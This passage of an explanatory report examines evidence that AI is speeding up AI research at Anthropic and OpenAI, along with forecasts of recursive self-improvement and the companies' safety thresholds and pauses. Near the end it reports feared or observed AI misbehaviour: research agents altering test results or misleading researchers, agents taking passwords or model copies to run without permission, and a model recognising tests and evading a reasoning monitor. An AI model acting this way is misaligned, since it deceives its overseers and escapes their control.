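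Ball's objection is compatible with METR's 80%, since agents that run on more chips are still AI, but it changes what to expect next. Suppose AI does ten times as much research at Anthropic as it did a year ago. If the models became ten times as productive on the same chips, then better models have produced more research, and the next improvement may do so again. If the company instead spends ten times as much on running models, the next tenfold increase in research will take another tenfold increase in spending. The real explanation is surely a mixture, and the public evidence doesn't show the proportions.

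OpenAI's figures suggest that spending on agents has grown too fast to continue at the same rate. At the 90th percentile, a researcher's daily use of agents tripled from about $7,500 in mid-August to $23,000 in October. If it kept tripling every two months, it would reach $17 million a day a year later. With cheaper models, the amount of work agents do could keep growing for longer than the spending, but dprkay expects only a few more doublings before the cost becomes unsustainable.

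Holtz and Krier's complaint about missing data is also fair, but the lack of access to METR's evidence should make outsiders equally less confident that the pace has or hasn't doubled. METR saw no sign that algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would stop further progress in the next twelve months. This conclusion is especially hard for outsiders to judge because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. METR itself isn't confident in it, since its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

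### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates the researchers' speedup. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence.

Her argument starts from effective compute. Let c be the yearly growth rate of training compute and d that of design, both in logarithms, so that effective compute grows at the rate c + d. If compute stays on its old trend, design has to supply the entire speed-up. Let s be how many times faster it must improve:

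c + s × d = 2 × (c + d)

s = 2 + c / d

If compute and design used to grow equally fast, c / d is 1, and design has to improve three times as fast to double the total.

Next, Cotra assumes that research depends equally on labour and experiment compute, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. Research effort is then the square root of the product of labour and compute. If compute stays on its old trend, making research s times as fast takes s² times as much labour. The table applies both steps to training compute that grows 5× a year.

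| Design's earlier gain per year | Design must improve faster by (s) | Labour needed (s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.5× | 12× |
| 5× | 3.0× | 9× |
| 10× | 2.7× | 7× |
| 25× | 2.5× | 6× |

Cotra estimates s at about 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain. Squaring the wider range gives a labour uplift of about 4 to 9.

Her last step raises the figure to around 10. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Before AI helped much, companies made up for discoveries getting harder by hiring and buying chips, but hiring has not sped up to match the faster progress.

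Cotra means that each researcher gets ten days' work done in one, as if thinking, reading and typing had all become ten times faster. She doesn't mean that each researcher has become a team of ten, which would lose a lot of time to coordination. She doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's research this much.

Each step of this calculation could be off by a lot. METR would not be surprised by an acceleration of 1.3 or 3 instead of 2. If compute and design grow equally fast, the same formulas give a labour uplift of 2.6 for an acceleration of 1.3 and 25 for an acceleration of 3, before the last correction. The square also depends on the equal weights. If compute has two-thirds of the weight, as companies' spending suggests, the square becomes a cube, and an s of 3 takes 27 times the labour.

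The correction for ideas getting harder to find may be the weakest part of this calculation. Suppose design used to improve 5× a year and has improved at three times that pace for three months, which puts it 2.2 times ahead of its old trend. If the returns to research, r, are 1, holding the pace now takes 2.2 times as much research effort as at the start, and therefore five times as much labour. The required uplift rises from 9 to 45. If r is 3, it rises only to about 15. Nobody at Anthropic has reported an uplift near 45. So if METR is right about the pace, the returns to research may be well above 1, something other than labour may have contributed substantially, or the pace may soon slow.

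The calculation also bears on the dispute over compute limits. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited labour could at most double the speed of research, so s could never reach 2.5. If AI labour alone doubled Anthropic's pace, the elasticity must be higher. But an acceleration of 1.3 would require an s of only 1.6, which is possible even with an elasticity of 0.5. Agents may also help researchers get more out of their chips, or experiment compute may have grown faster than before.

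### Twelve times faster, by their own account

Cotra's 10× is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls, they reported in October that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. A few months earlier, the figure for Claude Mythos 5 had been half that. Under Cotra's assumptions of equal weights and equal growth, and without the correction for harder ideas, a 12-fold productivity gain would make overall progress 2.2 times as fast.

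This agreement is weaker than it looks. Cotra's method could produce any figure from 2.6 to 25 within METR's margin, which would include most answers the staff could plausibly have given. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people voted with emoji and put little effort into their answers.

A few enthusiasts can also raise an average substantially. If eight people in a group of ten answer 5 and two answer 40, the average is 12. Similarly, in an earlier Anthropic safety report, the median uplift reported by heavy users of the model was 2×, but the mean was over 3×, according to *wunan's shortform*. In a May review, METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

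People may also report how much faster they work with AI, when what matters here is how much more valuable their work is. Suppose a researcher now makes thirty charts a day with an agent's help, when one a day used to be enough. Making all thirty by hand would take far longer, so the researcher might honestly report working "twelve times faster", but most of the extra charts may not be worth much. In another survey, METR (2026) asked about both speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said the work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. People who answered the question about value estimated an increase of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

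Cotra's uplift is closer to a measure of value than of speed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a 4× uplift as one where a company would be just as happy if its staff lost all AI help but could fit four hours of work, including meetings, into every hour. The piece says Anthropic was very unlikely to have reached even 4× by this definition when its staff reported that figure for Mythos Preview. An average uplift of 12× would mean that Anthropic would do as well with no AI if its researchers could fit twelve days of work into each day.

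Records of finished work don't rely on memory, but they can overstate productivity gains. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) tried several economic models, and all of them imply an uplift above 2× from coding agents alone if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* casts doubt on that assumption, warning that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If agents write twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase is fourfold. Others at METR also disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

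OpenAI's survey about giving up compute to keep the agents also asked staff about a trade closer to Redwood's. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team's people as an alternative to 30% of its compute. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, the agents multiply its labour by 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7, which is far below 12. The companies and models differ, and a guess about an imaginary trade isn't a measurement either, but a question about the whole team at least makes people consider what they would lose. The two answers together also imply a weight of about 0.6 on compute, not far from Cotra's assumption of equal weights.

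### OpenAI's slower index

OpenAI keeps its own version of Epoch AI's index, which appears to show a much smaller speedup. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, the score has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch AI estimates for the period since late 2024. For Anthropic, dprkay uses a recent trend of about 29 points a year, which would put the company's earlier pace at about 15 points a year if METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speedup is right.

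OpenAI's 17% compares one company's internal models with a public index that covers many companies, and the periods overlap, so it is not an acceleration in METR's sense. A proper comparison would set OpenAI's recent pace against its own earlier pace on the same tests, as METR did for Anthropic. An average since August 2025 would also hide most of a speed-up that began in the summer of 2026. Points on the two companies' internal indexes may not mean the same thing either, because each company chooses its own tests.

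Even so, the difference is hard to reconcile with the idea that heavy use of agents doubles the pace of any AI company. OpenAI's researchers also use agents on a huge scale, but OpenAI warned in September that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with the growth in code and experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks. Under Cotra's assumptions of equal weights and equal growth, an uplift of 1.7 gives an overall acceleration of only about 1.15. Anthropic may have better research agents or use them better, in which case OpenAI's own index should start to rise faster as its agents improve. Or Anthropic's baseline may make its speedup look larger than it is.

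## What forecasters expect and why they disagree

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group, forecast that AI would probably take over AI research during 2027. In spring 2026, the median expert on a large forecasting panel expected human-level AI around 2050. The two groups disagree about how fast AI is improving, but they are also forecasting different events.

### How forecasters arrive at a date

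Forecasters pick a milestone, extend a measured trend until it reaches that milestone, and then estimate how much faster AI would improve afterwards. The AI Futures Project uses four milestones:

- Automated coder: an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
- Superhuman AI researcher: the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.
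- Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI): AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- Superintelligence: AI is much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks.

At first, the group extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizons to predict when coding would be automated. But nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder would need, and the measurements are noisy. METR gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026). If horizons double every four months, that interval spans about 15 months of progress.

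In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore gave most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that the part above 1 grows exponentially:

months left = doubling time × log₂((uplift of an automated coder − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the group, estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the automated coder at about May 2028. Other plausible inputs change the date a lot:

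| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | May 2029 | July 2028 |
| 2× | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 4× | September 2027 | May 2027 |

The 1.2 is the top of the range METR measured in its follow-up study of programmers, and the 4 comes from Anthropic's staff survey. The faster doubling time also comes from Anthropic's surveys, adjusted because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of trend. Kokotajlo chose five months partly because he deferred to colleagues who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

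Forecasters estimate the time between milestones using a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 5 means that a company makes as much research progress in a week as it would in five weeks without AI. If people alone would need four years to get from an automated coder to a superhuman researcher, a constant multiplier of 5 would cut that to under ten months. In practice, the multiplier would rise along the way. The August update also added the time needed to train each new model, which slowed the simulated progress somewhat. Since August, the group's dates have assumed that companies go as fast as the technology permits, with no deliberate slowdown. Its earlier forecasts were less clear about this.

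### AI 2027 and what happened to it

The group's best-known forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, summarises it. AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research substantially. AI passes the human level around the middle of that year, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028.

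Readers often took 2027 as the date that all the authors expected. In fact Eli Lifland, another co-author, had a median of 2030 for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder. The group has since revised its forecasts in both directions:

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding comes 3 to 5 years later than in the *AI 2027* model |
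| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier again, with a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027, with a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 (all authors) |

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) attributes the December revision to later dates largely to a lower estimate of how much AI would help before it could automate all coding. METR found that Anthropic's pace had doubled, mostly because of AI that still works under human direction, which directly contradicts that assumption.

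In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues conclude from METR's report that AI alone now speeds up progress to 1.7 times its past rate. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They calculate that this speed-up puts the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

Three months earlier, in August, the same group had found that the world was moving at only 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Both findings can be true, because the August figure averages many measures and the November one uses only one. But in August, uplift from AI lagged much further behind the scenario than most other measures, and the November claim concerns something closely related. For that to reverse in three months, either AI's contribution grew very quickly or one of the estimates was badly off.

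METR would not be surprised by a total acceleration of only 1.3. If AI accounted for 80% of that increase, its contribution would be about 1.24, well within what people expected. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for this year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter. So the summer forecasts are wrong only if METR's central estimate is roughly right.

The group extended the new trend in several ways. Extending the growth in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments, put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027. Using Anthropic's figures on how much research Claude leads gave late 2027, and using staff's reports of their own uplift gave mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, came from running the full model many times and keeping only the runs in which AI's speed-up had reached 1.7 by November 2026. That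 speed-up was very unlikely under the model, so the remaining runs are unusual, and any error in them carries over into the forecast.

Agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them depend on METR's report or on Anthropic's own figures. In August, Kokotajlo was struck that three methods gave him nearly the same date for an automated coder. But he had guessed the inputs to all three himself, and the group acknowledges that it may have unconsciously favoured its existing views.

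Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He notes that past observations are noisy and that a small error in estimating how fast an exponential is speeding up can shift the predicted date a lot. He would still be surprised if nothing close to such a system existed by the end of 2028.

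### Superintelligence within a year

Ajeya Cotra's extrapolation gives the earliest date. If AI already helps Anthropic's researchers get about ten times as much done, better AI should speed them up further and so help them produce still better AI sooner. Cotra writes that the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year" (quoted in Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026).

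A simple model shows what such a short timeline needs. Let x be the progress a company makes from now on, counted in years' worth at the old rate. Let p be its present pace, and D the amount of progress that it takes to double the pace:

pace = p × 2^(x/D)

time until the pace becomes infinite = D / (p × ln 2)

The pace can't really become infinite, but the formula gives roughly how long it would take progress to become extremely fast. For a company at twice the old pace, that is 9 months if D is one year's worth of progress, 17 months if D is two years' worth, and nearly three years if D is four years' worth.

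Lifland and colleagues ran one version of their model with an AI speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. The speed-up therefore grew by half a doubling in six months, while a company would have made about nine months' worth of progress. A full doubling, D, would take about 18 months' worth of progress, which leaves about 13 months, close to Cotra's estimate of one year. But if the speed-up in May was already 1.4, the same calculation leaves two years. Nobody has measured the May speed-up well enough to tell which estimate is right.

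The model also keeps D constant. If each discovery makes the next one much harder, D grows, and the pace may level off instead of continuing to increase. A shortage of chips for experiments would have the same effect. The dispute over the returns to research is about how much harder each discovery makes the next. The group's November update mentions a small model by Tom Davidson that also gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if software progress can keep accelerating without new hardware. In 2025, Davidson put the chance of a large software explosion at 10–40%.

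Cotra makes clear that the year depends on acceleration compounding. She calls her tenfold uplift very uncertain and says that substantially more or less is plausible. She thinks the debate most needs far more and better evidence. Her argument is a good reason to take a date in 2027 seriously, but it doesn't show that such a date is more likely than not.

People who attribute the acceleration to money expect later dates for a different reason. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If so, a company would have to keep raising its spending to hold the new pace, and the supply of investment and chips would set the limit. METR is confident that training compute isn't the cause, but companies also spend money on other things.

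Benjamin Todd's forecast has become much earlier. In the spring of 2026 he thought AI made researchers about 1.6 times as productive, too little to speed up progress much. He expected an intelligence explosion in three to four years if the existing trend continued, or one to two if progress was speeding up. In November he extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

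### Dates for different milestones

OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028, soon after the dates from the AI Futures Project, and says it is making strong progress, according to The Indian Express. This is a goal rather than a forecast, and a company preparing to sell a product has reasons to choose an ambitious one. A September 2026 paper whose more than 20 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic gives a similar date. Some of its tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI will automate research projects that take people months, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame.

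The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel separates the milestones most sharply. Salvaggio quotes his November predictions that AI was "a couple of months away" from matching the best people at AI research but might take until 2030 to match the best experts in every field. The gap of up to three years suggests that Patel expects AI's progress to spread from AI research to other work much more slowly than it would in a sudden explosion.

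The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about a milestone closer to Patel's later one, though easier in one respect. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests.

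An AI could take over AI research long before it was a better lawyer or negotiator than most professionals, so these dates don't directly contradict a forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2028. But if such a researcher quickly led to superintelligence, AGI would follow within a year or two. So someone who expects AGI in 2050 must think that people will still do some of the AI research for a long time, or that the gains from automating it will stay narrow. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's investigation began.

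The wording of a question can matter even more than the choice of milestone. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, who gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. Most AI researchers seem to have no settled view on either question, so surveys of them are weak evidence against a forecast that spells out its steps.

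### Whether benchmark gains reach untidy work

Most of the early dates depend on scores from tasks with clear instructions and answers. Lee notes that in workplaces one task often depends on another, goals change, and people may disagree about whether a job was done well. The sceptics think AI's weakness at this kind of work will delay recursive self-improvement by years.

Ramez Naam has the best data for this view. His comparison of benchmarks with real tasks at OpenAI found a 33-fold gap, and the gap with the original *AI 2027* scenario is more than 100-fold. The 33-fold gap matters less than it seems, because it is only five doublings. AI would close it in 20 months if the length of real tasks that AI can do doubled every four months, or in five years if that length doubled once a year.

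Naam finds that the real task length at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than either the scenario or the benchmark trend predicted. This supports the slower case, though four months is a short period and OpenAI's researchers may have been handing over harder work.

Salvaggio's objection is that many agents at one company are copies of the same model, so they tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. He compares an unattended self-improvement loop to a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker, where each pass amplifies the same sound until only noise is left. The agents in Anthropic's alignment experiment had this problem too, but people fixed it easily by giving each agent a different starting point. So Salvaggio's argument counts more against strong recursion, in which no people are involved, than against the accelerating research that METR studied.

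Cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismissed *AI 2027* as a work of fiction, according to the Guardian, as cited in Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. He has long argued that language models become unreliable when a problem differs from those in their training data. Research consists largely of such problems, so if Marcus is right, agents will speed up routine experiments but rarely find a new method. The OpenAI researcher's claim that Codex provided key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra is a small piece of evidence against his view.

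Yann LeCun, who used to lead AI research at Meta, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He thinks that a system has to learn how the physical world behaves, mostly from seeing it, before it can plan well, and that text contains too little of this knowledge. The argument has some force against TED-AI but less against an automated AI researcher, whose experiments are code run on computers.

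In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation with Cotra, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone could make agents reliable. An agent that could dependably shop or plan a wedding would change his mind, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell, because he expects costs to fall quickly.

### Forecasts that were too slow or too fast

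Short-term forecasts of technical progress have mostly underestimated its pace. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains that Greenblatt revised his views in early 2026 after several models in a row beat his expectations. He limits this revision to software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, the kind on which AI improves fastest. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* criticised the use of METR's trend to justify short timelines, but in 2026 its author added a note that this criticism looked wrong.

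Longer-range forecasts have also moved earlier. A widely read model from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, forecast human-level AI from the compute it would need, first for about 2050 and later for about 2040. In 2023 Davidson added the effect of AI on AI research to the model, as Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes. His prediction, which can't be tested yet, was that about three years would pass between AI that could do 20% of all human jobs, by economic value, and AI that could do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year.

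*AI 2027* predicted faster change than occurred on most of the measures that its authors graded in August, and much faster change in politics and public attention. In the scenario, China had brought its AI projects together under the state by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened. It also predicted better security at the leading company by then than the company has. But the scenario puts Chinese developers about six months behind the leader, and the capabilities index suggests the actual gap is about four months. Its chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", also held up well.

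Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 is even bolder. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argued that it was unlikely to come true. The couple of months Patel predicted will end at about the same time, so both predictions will be among the first to be proved right or wrong.

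## What developers have promised and done about pausing

If AI does take over most AI research in 2027, the companies will be the first to decide whether to carry on, under safety policies that they wrote and can rewrite. These policies consist mainly of what Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, calls if-then commitments, which are promises to take certain precautions or to stop if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous capability. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026, in some cases for several weeks, after security failures or warnings. Neither has announced a pause in response to AI speeding up AI research, yet OpenAI has released a model that it rates "High" for self-improvement, and Anthropic may already have crossed the threshold it set for itself.

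### How a threshold works

OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets levels of capability in areas such as cybersecurity, biological weapons and AI self-improvement. The cybersecurity rules had a full trial in 2026 with GPT-6 Astra:

1. OpenAI had defined the "Critical" level in advance. As OpenAI explains it, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when someone gives it only a general goal.
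2. In early August, preliminary tests of Astra were so strong that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level. It paused all work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).
3. Experts then tested the model further. Astra combined unknown flaws to get past the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, as Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes, and on 1 September OpenAI declared it Critical.
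4. OpenAI isolated its internal work on Astra more strictly, encrypted saved copies of the model and strengthened its protections against harmful use. It began releasing Astra on 3 September.

The April 2025 version of the framework requires OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had been working on those safeguards for weeks before it issued its most serious rating, so a restricted release followed two days later. A company that judges its own safeguards adequate need not stop for long, even at the highest level.

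Self-improvement is harder to test than hacking. Testers can see whether a model breaks into a test system, but to measure how much AI speeds up a whole research organisation, a company has to compare its pace with the pace it would have had without AI. Limiting what customers can do with a model, the usual precaution, also helps less with self-improvement. It protects the public from hackers, but the main user of a model that does AI research is the company that built it. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, OpenAI warned in its 2023 framework that a model able to improve itself could gain abilities faster than people could react.

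### Where the companies draw the line

The definitions below come from OpenAI's framework of April 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as revised in July 2026, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

| Level | What the company measures | Baseline | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | AI helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | The same researchers in 2024 | Meet its "High" standard of security |
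| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the usual time for several months | The pace of 2024 | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | AI speeds up research enough for two years of progress in one | The earlier pace of progress | Have stronger protection against theft and closer internal monitoring in place |
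| Google DeepMind, acceleration | The use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster, for example twice as fast | The pace of 2020–2024 | Protect the model better against theft and review the case for its safety |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | The human team | Protect the model better still, and review the case for its safety |

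Only OpenAI's Critical level comes with an explicit halt, and it is also by far the hardest to reach. Cotra's method for converting faster progress into research labour gives a rough idea of the distance. Under her assumptions of equal growth and equal weights,

labour needed = (2a − 1)²

where a is how many times faster overall progress becomes. Anthropic's line and Google DeepMind's acceleration level both correspond to a = 2, or 9 times the labour. OpenAI's Critical level corresponds to a = 5, or 81 times. Its High level needs much less. An assistant as productive as the researcher would double the labour, and by the same formula that makes progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

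Anthropic first set thresholds for AI research capabilities well before AI noticeably sped up that research. In March 2025 it said it would add protections if a model could fully automate the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, or could make scaling accelerate too much, as NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reported. Its baseline for the second condition was the period from 2018 to 2024, when it estimated that effective compute grew about 35× a year. Two years of progress in one would therefore mean growth of 35², or roughly 1,000×. If training compute grows 5× a year, better design normally supplies the other 7×, but it would have to supply about 245× in the accelerated year.

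A company can also measure its pace only after the fact. If OpenAI reached five times its 2024 pace and took three months to confirm that the speed-up would last, it would by then have made progress that would have taken 15 months at the 2024 pace. That is presumably why the Critical level can also be met by a superhuman AI scientist, which OpenAI could test for before the speed-up showed up in its models.

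### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first policy of this kind. It promised to put more capable models behind stronger safeguards, to pause training if the safeguards weren't ready, and to define each safety level before its models reached the one below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under its third level without fully keeping the last promise. Anthropic replied that it had changed the rule in October 2024, and that its policy contained capability thresholds for the fourth level. However, the policy lacked the detailed warning-sign tests that Anthropic had promised in 2023.

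The larger change came on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of the policy took effect. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic promised instead to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

Anthropic gave competition as its main reason. It argued that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses the chance to do safety research on the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models. The company also found that tests often did not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that no company could meet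 some of the strictest security requirements without government help.

Chris Painter, policy director at METR, worried that without fixed tripwires the danger could rise gradually and never reach a point that made anyone stop. Anthropic's exception, under which it would consider stopping if it had a significant lead, does little to address that concern. By thezvi's account, Epoch AI's index put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra about level in November, and on that evidence Anthropic has no such lead. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a different exception, which allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

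Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, had defended frequent revision in advance. He compared such commitments to an early version of a product, which a company tests and improves. He suggested that scholars should worry less about the commitments' lack of rigour and more about how often companies revise them and whether they eventually settle the open questions. This is a good defence of making a vague threshold more precise, but a weaker defence of dropping the pause. Companies promise in advance to pause because stopping will look expensive when the time comes.

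### Anthropic at its own threshold

Anthropic changed its threshold for AI research again in July 2026. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published the following month and covering February to July, still placed its models below the threshold and rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, found Anthropic noticeably less confident in that rating because its best tests no longer distinguished between its models.

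METR agreed in November that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, even though it thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Both can be true because Anthropic meant the threshold as an early warning. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal, and to be monitoring all activity within its AI development, by the time its models reach the threshold. If they reached it in July, those measures were due by then.

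Whether Anthropic crossed the threshold depends partly on which causes of the doubling count. On METR's central estimates, Anthropic is just short of the threshold if AI has to supply the whole doubling, and at the threshold if any cause counts. METR's margin of error is far wider than the gap between the two. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra read both METR's report and the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

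OpenAI treated Astra as potentially Critical for cybersecurity as soon as it could not rule that level out. Anthropic had been similarly cautious in May 2025, when it put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because the model might help novices make biological weapons. If Anthropic had applied the same standard to automated research, a private estimate just below two, with a wide margin of error, would have been enough for it to treat the threshold as crossed in August.

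METR had criticized Anthropic's evidence before. Anthropic's February report called the risk from automated research very low. Most of the tests had become too easy for the models, so that conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based only on what Anthropic presented. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it can do all of it. By November, METR thought this was probably happening.

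In the filing for its planned stock-market listing, Anthropic warned investors that its models "may imminently" meet the self-improvement threshold. Companies have to disclose serious risks in such a document, and investors can sue over omissions, so the warning shows that Anthropic took the possibility seriously, though it didn't commit to a date. Anthropic has had no requirement to pause at that threshold since February, although Financial Express, in its account of the filing, wrote that reaching a company's self-improvement threshold makes a pause mandatory.

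Sam McCandlish, who is accountable for the policy as Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, responded to METR on the day it published. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, he wrote that Anthropic's promised report on its own pace would also cover new security measures and the company's compliance with the policy, but he didn't mention a pause.

### A High rating for GPT-6.2 Astra

On 17 November 2026 OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its High threshold for self-improvement and that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol does not. It published the finding in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and launched both models the same day, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI calls Astra the first model at this level that it is deploying externally, which does not rule out that an unreleased model reached the level earlier.

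According to passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI is especially worried about two kinds of harm. First, a model that does research could corrupt it, for example by altering test results, producing unsuitable training data or misleading researchers about an experiment. Each contribution might look like ordinary work, and the damage would appear only when the company used that research to build or check another model. Second, an agent could obtain passwords or copies of a model and run without permission.

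OpenAI extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and strengthened the containment around internal training and testing. It also limited access to a version of Astra that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests, though this relates more to the model's Critical rating for cybersecurity. The High level requires better security, which OpenAI says it provided, but not a pause.

The newsletter's author, Zvi Mowshowitz, credits OpenAI with admitting that Astra had reached the level, but doubts that the measures would be enough when they were most needed. Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at getting past a monitor that reads its written reasoning. If a model behaves differently when tested, both its rating and its safeguards could be less reliable. Mowshowitz also notes that Astra and Sol score almost the same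 on OpenAI's version of the capabilities index. Their two ratings may therefore reflect a small difference near the threshold, in which case the next Sol will probably cross it.

### The pauses of 2026

Developers did stop work several times in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic acted each time on cybersecurity or on the control of their agents.

| When | What came before | What stopped | What happened next |
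|---|---|---|---|
| August, OpenAI | Early tests suggested that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity | Work on Astra that fell short of the new security rules | Release began on 3 September |
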